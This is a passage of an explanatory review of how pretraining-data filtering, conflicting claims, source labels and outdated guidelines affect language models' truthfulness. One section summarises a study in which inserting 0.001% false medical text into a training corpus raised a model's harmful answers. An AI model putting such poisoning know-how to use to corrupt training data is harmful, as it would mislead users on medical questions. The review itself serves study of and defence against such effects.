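Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a stricter filter selects text more like the trusted set, as many builders assume. They filtered the same web text using several trusted sets and a range of cut-offs, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the results. They then measured each model's accuracy on easy ARC questions and its loss on the trusted set. If the assumption were correct, this loss should have fallen steadily as the filter became stricter.

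Accuracy mostly rose as the filter became stricter, but for most trusted sets the loss fell at first and then rose. With two of these sets, one of instructions answered by language models and one of knowledge-rich web documents, the strictest filters led to a higher loss than no filter. The loss fell steadily only when the trusted set consisted of the ARC questions themselves.

The score formula explains this. A strict cut-off removes documents like the footballer's biography, which are typical of the trusted set but also common on the web. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one trusted set into ten groups by quality score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring documents also most resembled the exam questions, which would explain why accuracy rose while the overall fit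 to the trusted set got worse.

They also compared filtering with a method that tries to match the trusted set as a whole. When the trusted set was the collection of instructions and answers, matching it gave a lower loss on that set but worse exam results than filtering. A builder who wants a corpus that resembles a collection of textbooks therefore can't rely on a classifier's top-scoring pages, even if training on them produces good exam scores.

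In one of their experiments, training on filtered web text gave higher accuracy than training on the trusted set the filter was meant to imitate (53.8% against 50.1%). This is less surprising because the trusted set was also web text. The researchers needed a trusted set large enough to train on, so they used a first filter to select the top 20% of web pages and treated those pages as trusted. They then trained a second classifier on those pages and used it to keep the top 1% of the web. The experiment therefore compares a narrow selection of web pages with a broader one, and it doesn't show whether filtered pages are better training text than journals or textbooks.

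Nait Saada and colleagues suggest another way to define quality. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner text should have a lower loss than a model trained on the dirtier text, even when both are tested on the dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents. It did not hold consistently for text ranked by the classifier, so they conclude that the classifier's score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. They recommend using a small trusted set to remove bad text from a large corpus, since the set itself has too little variety to train on.

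### Training on the whole crawl

Stanford researchers Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ask in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether filtering is necessary. Most studies compare filters at a fixed amount of compute. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the best result each dataset could give with a larger model and longer training, including many passes through the same text.

They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's web crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

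| Text | Share of the pool left | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages identified as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's full set of cleaning rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's complete filter, including its classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

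The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on most of the filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The best result overall came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool.

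Because 14 million tokens could be too few to train any sizeable model, the researchers enlarged the most strictly filtered dataset to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

The main measure in these experiments was loss, averaged over two collections of filtered web text (one of them FineWeb-Edu) and one of text written by a language model. These collections should have favoured the filtered versions, which makes the result more convincing as a finding about prediction. It is weak evidence about truthfulness, as the knuckle-cracking example showed. The researchers did not test truthfulness, but they did try three sets of easy exam questions, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trends.

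Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the pool. They used either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words in random order, the latter in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. The model with 330 million parameters did nearly as well with the random letters as without them, and it did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

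This robustness makes sense for junk that a model can recognise. The researchers suggest that a large model can process bad text separately from good text, and they prove a version of this for a much simpler mathematical model. Scrambled text did harm only at the first word of a document, where no earlier text shows whether the document is scrambled. A false claim in a well-written article poses the same problem throughout the article, because nothing in the wording marks it as false.

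### How far the result extends to real training runs

The amount of training needed for the unfiltered text to overtake the RefinedWeb version grew quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens and project that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training. They estimate that the largest known training runs used around $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. Training a model with $M$ parameters on $N$ tokens takes about $6MN$ operations, so $10^{30}$ operations would correspond to a model with about 170 trillion parameters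 trained on four passes through the whole crawl.

Two ways of extending the trend gave similar answers, but the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool the researchers tested. The projection also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, which is a fairly loose filter. The crawl dates from before 2023, so it contains little text written by AI. The researchers don't know whether AI-written pages would change the result, which is a concern because such pages are fluent even when their facts are invented.

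### True and false claims in the discarded text

Mohri and colleagues accept that some text could make a model of any size worse. If enough pages name Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model will learn this error. They warn about false text that looks identical to good text, but argue that the web contains relatively little of it.

To check this, they took exam questions from four MMLU subjects, searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of supporting and refuting pages.

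| Subject | Supporting pages | Refuting pages |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, though most of the matching pages did neither. The check was small, and the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords to make searching easier. Few web pages dispute the facts in an astronomy exam, but for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the balance could easily be reversed.

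Whether a filter improves the balance depends on how often it keeps pages of each kind. Let $q$ be the share of pages on a question that have the right answer, $a$ the share of those pages that the filter keeps, and $b$ the share of wrong pages that it keeps. After filtering, the share with the right answer is

$$q' = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b},$$

which is higher than $q$ only if $b$ is smaller than $a$. Mohri and colleagues prove an equivalent condition in a simplified model of how a trained network answers questions.

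A filter might keep 20% of the pages that answer a question correctly and 10% of those that answer it wrongly. If 94 of 100 pages are right, as in astronomy, filtering raises the share of right pages to 97%. If the question involves a myth and only 30 of 100 pages are right, the filter keeps 6 right pages and 7 wrong ones. The share of right pages rises from 30% to 46%, but the myth is still the more common answer.

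Gururangan and colleagues' result suggests that $a$ and $b$ are about equal for news articles and GPT-3's filter. In that case, the filter removes most of both the accurate and the inaccurate text without changing the balance between them. Developers can estimate both rates before training by having people fact-check a few hundred accepted and rejected pages on the same questions. This would cost far less than training even one small model.

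### Rare facts need many mentions

Discarding text can keep a model from learning rare facts, even when the balance of claims stays the same. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mentioned the subject together with the answer. A fact that appears on only a few pages is hard to learn, and a strict filter can easily remove all of those pages.

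Suppose a filter keeps 2% of pages, regardless of whether they mention a particular fact. If 100 pages mention the fact, there is a 13% chance that the filter discards all of them. If 10 pages mention it, the chance is 82%. A model asked about that fact may then hallucinate an answer. Mohri and colleagues likewise note about their own condition that a filter strict enough to remove everything relevant to a question makes the answer worse, even if it also removes every false page.

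Filtering removes some topics more than others. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to measure how well models trained on each dataset predicted different parts of Wikipedia.

| Part of Wikipedia | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
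|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Biology | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| The arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the filter helped with science and hurt with sport and entertainment. Perplexity doesn't measure how many facts a model knows, but a model that predicts articles about films badly has probably learned less about films. Tests based on school exams would hardly reveal this gap, even though users often ask about films and football.

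Junk text can also keep a model from learning rare facts. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found with artificial data that junk text greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. This finding fits the poor results of the smallest models on unfiltered text, and it suggests that a small model may retain more facts if it is trained on fewer useless pages.

### Why filtering still pays at today's budgets

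Developers rarely have enough computing power to train on everything. If a model can read only a small part of the web, an unfiltered corpus is just a random sample, which also leaves out most mentions of any fact. In this invented example, a crawl of 10 trillion tokens mentions a fact 1,000 times and the filter keeps a tenth of the text:

| Training text | Mentions read with a budget of 1 trillion tokens | Mentions read with a budget of 10 trillion tokens |
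|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100 | 1,000 |
| Filtered, keeping 20% of the pages with the fact | 200 | 200, ten times each |
| Filtered, keeping 5% of the pages with the fact | 50 | 50, ten times each |

With the smaller budget, filtering doubles the mentions of a fact whose pages score well and halves the mentions of one whose pages score badly. With the larger budget, the unfiltered model trains on more distinct mentions of both kinds of fact, and distinct mentions usually help more than repeated ones. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computing power is the limit.

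In *TBDFILTERING*, a 2026 Google study, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, with or without filtering. For models trained on FineWeb, this was about 4% of the available text in both cases. Their filter raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 1% to 5% in relative terms, so a 5% gain would take a score from 40 to 42.

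The gains varied a lot by benchmark. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, tested for comparison, improved ARC scores by 11% on average but changed most other scores by less than 1%, sometimes for the worse. MMLU scores were mostly close to chance, so they provide little evidence about any of the filters.

One of the grading prompts that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used does mention truth. Its weights are 40% for language, 40% for knowledge and 20% for safety and reliability, and it instructs the grading model to mark down misinformation and pseudoscience. If the model applied those weights literally, a fluent and detailed page of misinformation could lose only the 20% for safety and reliability and still score 4 out of 5.

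To save money, the researchers also had the model grade less than 10% of the text. They grouped pages with similar content, had it grade a sample from each group and used the average to decide whether to keep the group. A page promoting a false cure can easily end up in the same group as pages explaining why the cure doesn't work, and then get much the same score. The prompt that mentioned reliability and the one that asked only about educational value gave similar overall gains, but none of the eight benchmarks measured truthfulness. A fair test of the reliability criterion would be to train one model on pages selected with it and another on pages selected without it, then compare their answers to questions about common myths.

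## How a model settles conflicting claims, and whether naming the source helps

Even a corpus made only of journals, textbooks and encyclopaedias contradicts itself. One paper reports an effect that a later one fails to find, or two Wikipedia articles give different years for the same event. A builder can't resolve all of these conflicts by hand, so the model learns from both sides. Minimising the loss pushes it to reproduce each claim about as often as the corpus does, as in the knuckle-cracking example. Whether training also favours the true claim when both appear equally often seems to depend on the kind of error.

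### Scattered errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested this with mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the errors were random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

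The main measure is the share of probability that the model gives to the correct solution:

$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error-making program could have written for that problem. There are 12 wrong solutions on average when the errors are random slips, and one when they follow a consistent rule. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score exactly 50%.

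| Parameters | Share of the correct solution, random errors | Share, one consistent false rule | Same, solutions of equal length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest model modestly preferred the truth to random errors. The smaller models scored lower, but they didn't necessarily favour the errors, because they also spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. After training on a corpus with no errors, the smallest model scored only 64% on a similar test, while the largest scored 99.7%.

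None of the models preferred correct solutions to ones that followed the consistent false rule. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. The type of error also affected how well the models solved new problems. The largest model solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the consistent rule.

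A likely reason is that a model can't predict a random slip from the problem, but can learn a false rule much as it learns a true one. Krestnikov tested this with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters. When the choice of wrong answer was random, the correct answer's share was 54% to 57%. When the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern a model can learn, the share fell to 43% to 45%. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus, so the models may have given the correct answer less probability without favouring the error.

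Models sometimes filter out consistent errors. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the later steps correct, and the largest model favored the correct solution over the false one 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

A test on ordinary prose gave a similar result for consistent errors. Krestnikov replaced names throughout 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of original and altered text, the models favoured the original version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of cases.

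### Why pairwise comparisons exaggerate the preference for truth

Most research on contradictory training data compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. The first version of Krestnikov's study did the same. A model can score well on this measure and still often answer wrongly. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest equally among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of only 5%, but the model would still answer wrongly half the time.

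This effect was large. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs but gave it only 59.0% of the probability. In another experiment, Krestnikov raised the number of false rules for each type of problem from one to two. The smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct solution's share of the probability hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). The first version had presented that rise as evidence that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress, or describe briefly, but Krestnikov withdrew this argument after measuring the shares.

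The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that pairs one true answer with one false answer can be distorted in the same way. If a corpus contains several competing myths about a question, a model trained on it may pick the true answer over each myth and still state a myth most of the time when it answers freely.

### Retracted findings as consistent errors

A retracted finding resembles a consistent error because later papers tend to repeat it in the same form. Misquotations usually vary more. If one author turns 42 abscesses into 42 patients, others are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. If Krestnikov's results carry over to scientific text, training should give a model some protection against varied misquotations but little or none against a repeated retracted claim.

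Repetition makes this worse. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. (Each problem had only one false solution here, so the pairwise score isn't inflated.) Random errors did much less harm, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, more than the 20% its frequency would suggest. Hsiao and Schneider looked at sentences that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and found about 17 that gave no warning for each one that did.

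The analogy is imperfect in several ways:

- Krestnikov's models learned almost nothing except the problems in front of them. A large model knows a lot of related biology and might find a false claim harder to fit with the rest. This would help least with obscure findings, which have few connections to anything else in the corpus.
- A false rule of algebra applies to thousands of problems, while a retracted finding is usually a single fact. The Wikipedia test is closer in this respect, but it also changed each name throughout the corpus.
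- Each false solution had a correct one to compete with. A retraction often leaves no competing claim, because the notice withdraws the finding without reporting the opposite.
- Some retracted findings are true.

The third difference probably makes real retractions harder for a model than the experiment, because the model has no correct answer to learn. The first difference makes them easier. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger and go through fine-tuning.

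### Models favour formal prose

The style of conflicting texts also affects which one a model learns from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two incompatible sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied and employer. They wrote five short biographies from each set, using one style for the first set and another for the second. They then trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, further on all of the biographies and checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability.

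| Conflicting styles | Facts on which the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The people were fictional, so neither version was true and the preference came from the style alone. It persisted when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so a simple match between the test and the training text can't explain it. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences. Within one family of models, the larger ones favoured newspapers more strongly. The preference also varied with the type of fact, as Llama 2 favoured newspapers over novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers.

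Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus, and give those more weight. To test this, they began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For some of the people, neutral text mostly supported the version from one group of newspapers. For others, the training data contained only one biography from each group and no neutral text, but the model still favoured the group that had been better supported elsewhere. The same method could remove the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style, or reverse it when nine out of ten neutral texts agreed with the novel-style version.

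This helps curation when a textbook contradicts a false rumour on social media, because the model already leans toward the textbook. But it hurts when the error is in scholarly prose. Critics often point out a paper's flaws on blogs and discussion sites long before the journal acts, and their informal corrections compete with a polished article. A strict filter for authoritative sources would make this worse by removing the corrections. Fabricated papers also benefit, because they imitate the style of real ones.

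The experiments used invented biographies and further training, so the strength of the preference in ordinary pretraining is unknown. A preference of about 60% is also weak enough that a modest difference in how often each claim is repeated could outweigh it. But the explanation, if correct, applies to whole sources as well as styles. If most of the corpus repeats a mistake, the model would treat a source that corrects it as less reliable.

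### Small amounts of false medical text

The best direct evidence for curation comes from a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which Alber and colleagues added false medical text to a training corpus. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false text made up only 0.001% of the corpus, but the trained model gave 4.8% more harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them. Its scores on standard benchmarks didn't change.

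Unlike most studies of training data, this one measured harmful medical claims, and it found an effect at a share of the training data that few builders would notice. Gracia estimates that peS2o contains roughly 12,200 retracted papers. If they average 6,000 tokens each (an assumed length), they would total 73 million tokens, or about 0.0005% of a corpus as large as the 15.1 trillion tokens used for the largest K2-Horizon model. That is half the share in the medical experiment, without counting papers that repeat the retracted papers' claims.

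However, retracted papers are spread across thousands of subjects. Text written to mislead people about medicine covers far fewer subjects and makes consistent false claims, the kind of error that Krestnikov's models failed to filter out. The prompts were also designed to provoke harmful answers, so ordinary users might see a smaller effect.

The result also shows that removing 90% of false text may not be enough. If false medical text makes up 0.01% of a corpus, removing 90% of it leaves 0.001%, which was enough to do harm in this experiment. A filter based on style would probably remove much less than 90% of false text that reads like a medical article.

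### Keeping the text and labelling its source

Deleting doubtful documents also deletes the true facts in them. Developers could instead keep the documents and label each one with its source, so that the model can learn to treat sources differently. Retraction notices label individual papers in this way, and web addresses can do the same for most other text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model read the address but was trained to predict only the document. For the last 10% they left the addresses out, because users rarely supply one. A model that had seen addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% over ten tests when given no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without them.

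With this final stage, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% across ten tests. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach the same score. Results on TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, were much less consistent.

| Model and training text | Average of ten tests, without and with addresses | TruthfulQA, without and with addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 51.5 → 51.7 | 39.2 → 37.9 |
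| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 → 56.7 | 35.2 → 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 → 59.8 | 38.1 → 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM (half as much text) | 57.8 → 58.4 | 35.2 → 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 → 54.0 | 36.7 → 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 (an older web dataset) | 50.5 → 51.6 | 32.0 → 39.5 |

The addresses raised the average in all six comparisons but raised the TruthfulQA score in only three, all with models of the same size. Across the four sizes trained on DCLM text, the gains and losses on TruthfulQA nearly cancel out. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and every TruthfulQA change except the one for C4 is small enough to be due to chance. Addresses therefore made training more efficient but had no reliable effect on truthfulness.

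TruthfulQA may also be a poor test for models this small. As the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on more text, its average rose from 48.7% to 55.7% while its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation that models repeat more falsehoods from the web as they get better at imitating it. The model trained with addresses throughout had the lowest average of any version but the highest TruthfulQA score in the table, 41.0%.

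When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a meaningless string of characters, the average was again 56.7%, so the benefit may not have come from identifying which sites people trust. Marking which documents come from the same place seems to be enough. The model could still have learned which groups of documents were most useful, which is one of two possible explanations Gao and colleagues list.

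They also put a web address in front of the test questions. An invented address suggesting a fact-checking quiz raised the TruthfulQA score of the model trained with addresses from 38.5% to 40.1%. But it also raised the ordinary model's score from 35.2% to 37.1%, so training with addresses doesn't explain the gain. Starting with Wikipedia's address made both models' writing less toxic (abusive or obscene), with a larger effect on the model trained with addresses. However, less toxic writing isn't necessarily more truthful.

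### Which labels work, and what they improve

Simple labels such as "trusted" or "unvetted" may be too coarse to speed up training. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, putting different kinds of label before each document. With either full web addresses or detailed scores for educational quality, the models needed only 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. A quality score rounded to three levels made no difference. Combining addresses with detailed scores gave no further benefit.

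The position of the source matters too. Full addresses raised the average over nine tests from 46.7% to 47.7% when they came before the text, but only to 46.8% when they came after it. Similarly, the model in Li and colleagues' study grouped the invented newspapers by reliability when their names came first, but not when they came last. Journal articles usually put the citation after the claim, so they may be badly arranged for this kind of learning.

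None of the nine tests that Fan and colleagues used measures truthfulness. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a drawback to labels. In its tests on artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden context from a short prompt. Many questions to chatbots are short and give no source, so this could matter in ordinary use.

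Developers have started labeling the training documents of large models for reasons other than truthfulness. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training documents began with their content type, language, subject area and source, so that the model would learn more from the same amount of data. *MAPLE* (2026) compares models trained with and without labels for addresses, countries and continents, which were meant to help the models give answers that suit a particular place.

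Labels may help a model store more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described a fixed group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, hardly any of which appeared twice. The junk reduced the useful knowledge the model could store by a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. Adding the same marker, with no explanation of its meaning, to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, and with 300 repetitions of each fact the loss disappeared.

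Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The marker increased the amount of knowledge the model stored. The junk biographies described other people and didn't contradict the useful ones, so the experiment didn't test how a model chooses between a true claim and a false one. It also didn't test whether storing more facts reduced hallucinations.

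### Learning which sources are reliable

The experiment most relevant to truthfulness is by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then further trained a model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

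The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers about them. When they asked about the new aliases, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. It had learned from the earlier text which tag to rely on, and this changed what it learned later. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It first appeared in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

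This is evidence that a source label can affect which claims a model takes up. But the data were artificial, and one result is hard to explain. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source without learning to favour the reliable one. When the model trained on all the text at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

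Another version of the experiment shows that a model can rely too much on a source that is usually right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the first tag correct for 95% of aliases and the second wrong for 95%. The model then relied on the first tag's false definitions more than on the second tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. A journal that is usually right could mislead a model in the same way when it is wrong. The researchers also warn that common misconceptions could gain credibility because so much text appears to support them.

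Naming sources in the prompt has similar weaknesses. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), all the models tested preferred information with a named source to conflicting information without one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites findings that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, but that repeating a weak source's claim several times reverses this preference. It also cites a large test in which models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

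Giving each source a single rating, even a perfect one, would miss differences between that source's claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites this as a core limitation of the approach. For example, a medical journal's sound and retracted papers share the same web address. Marking the retracted papers individually would separate them, but reviews and guidelines that repeat their claims would still have the labels of trusted publishers.

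## Outdated claims in trusted texts

A publisher's name doesn't show whether a claim is still current. If a medical association publishes a guideline in 2012 and replaces it in 2020, both versions stay in the archive, written with equal confidence. The older one has an advantage in a training corpus because other authors have had eight more years to cite and summarise it.

### Why trusted text tends to be old

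Vetting takes time. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 systematic reviews and found a median of 8 months between the last search for studies and publication. The longest gap was almost four years. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a finding that half of the reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews, came out more than two years after the authors' original plan.

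Reviews then stay in use for years. *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* looked at 501 Cochrane reviews. Only 30% had a literature search from the previous two years, Cochrane's recommended interval for updates. Textbooks and guidelines have a similar cycle, and libraries and course websites keep the old editions when new ones appear.

### How fast medical knowledge changes

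In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of treatments published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for new evidence that changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed its size by at least half, or would affect doctors' decisions, such as news of a harm. Such evidence appeared for 57 of the reviews, after a median of 5.5 years. For 23% it appeared within two years, and for 7% it already existed when the review was published.

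If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, the share still current after $t$ years is $2^{-t/5.5}$. This predicts that 22% go out of date within two years, close to the 23% observed. For a corpus with equal numbers of reviews from each of the past 20 years, the share still current would be

$$\frac{1}{20}\int_0^{20} 2^{-t/5.5}\,dt \approx 0.36.$$

By this rough estimate, 64% of the reviews need an update. Their conclusions may still be true, since a treatment can work even if new trials halve its estimated benefit.

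Estimates of how often conclusions change vary widely. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies in which only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews changed the results and conclusions. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) cite figures of 20% to 30% in *Facts Fade Fast*. In their own data, the verdict changed for 512 (33%) of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once.

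Much of the disagreement may come from what counts as a change. Vladika and colleagues used three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information. Of the 512 verdicts that changed, 237 started as "not enough information" and 160 ended there. The other 115, about 7% of the 1,535 questions, switched between "supported" and "refuted". A model that repeats one of those 115 old verdicts asserts the opposite of the current one, while a model that repeats an old "not enough information" is only too cautious.

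Official advice also changes when a trial shows that a common treatment doesn't work. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,017 reports of randomised trials. Of these, 1,644 tested practices that doctors already used, and 396 of those (24%) found the practice no better than an older or lesser alternative. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a 2009 trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't.

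The 24% figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Later systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals. For most of the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or there were none. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices (13%) in cancer journals.

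### Do models give the outdated answer?

Vladika and colleagues put their 512 questions to eight models from 2023 to early 2025 and asked for one of the three verdicts. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With 512 questions, chance could easily move a score by 4 points, so only GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral 24B were clearly above 33%.

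Two of the eight models had extra training on biomedical papers, including the abstracts of all the Cochrane reviews in the test. Both gave outdated verdicts about 37% of the time, so there is no sign that this authoritative text kept them current. However, the researchers didn't test the same models without the extra training, so its effect is unknown.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a medical guideline had changed. The options were the current answer, the outdated one, two plausible answers found in neither version of the guideline, and "I don't know". A model that was only guessing would choose the outdated answer about half as often as the other two wrong answers combined.

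| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Other two wrong answers combined | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

The remaining answers were invalid. Outdated answers made up 84% of GPT-5's wrong choices, so it had clearly learned some of the old guidance. The share was 64% for the much smaller Llama model. As models learn more medicine, a larger share of their remaining errors may be claims that used to be correct. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy in the table but gave the fewest false answers, because it often declined to answer.

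Accuracy fell steadily as the newest guideline became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text. Vladika and colleagues found some support for this in OLMo 2's public training corpus, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones.

When Guan and colleagues asked what a guideline from a particular past year recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. The models often knew both versions but seemed unsure which belonged to which year, so they don't simply prefer old guidance.

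### Training on text from different years

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that directly measured the effect of a corpus's age. The researchers trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, using examples from one year at a time, and tested it on examples from every year.

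Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, and fine-tuning on examples from the test year didn't remove this loss. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores much more, by 2.8 points, so recent fine-tuning data still helped a great deal. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on old Polish text, cites a 2022 study in which further pretraining also recovered only part of the loss.

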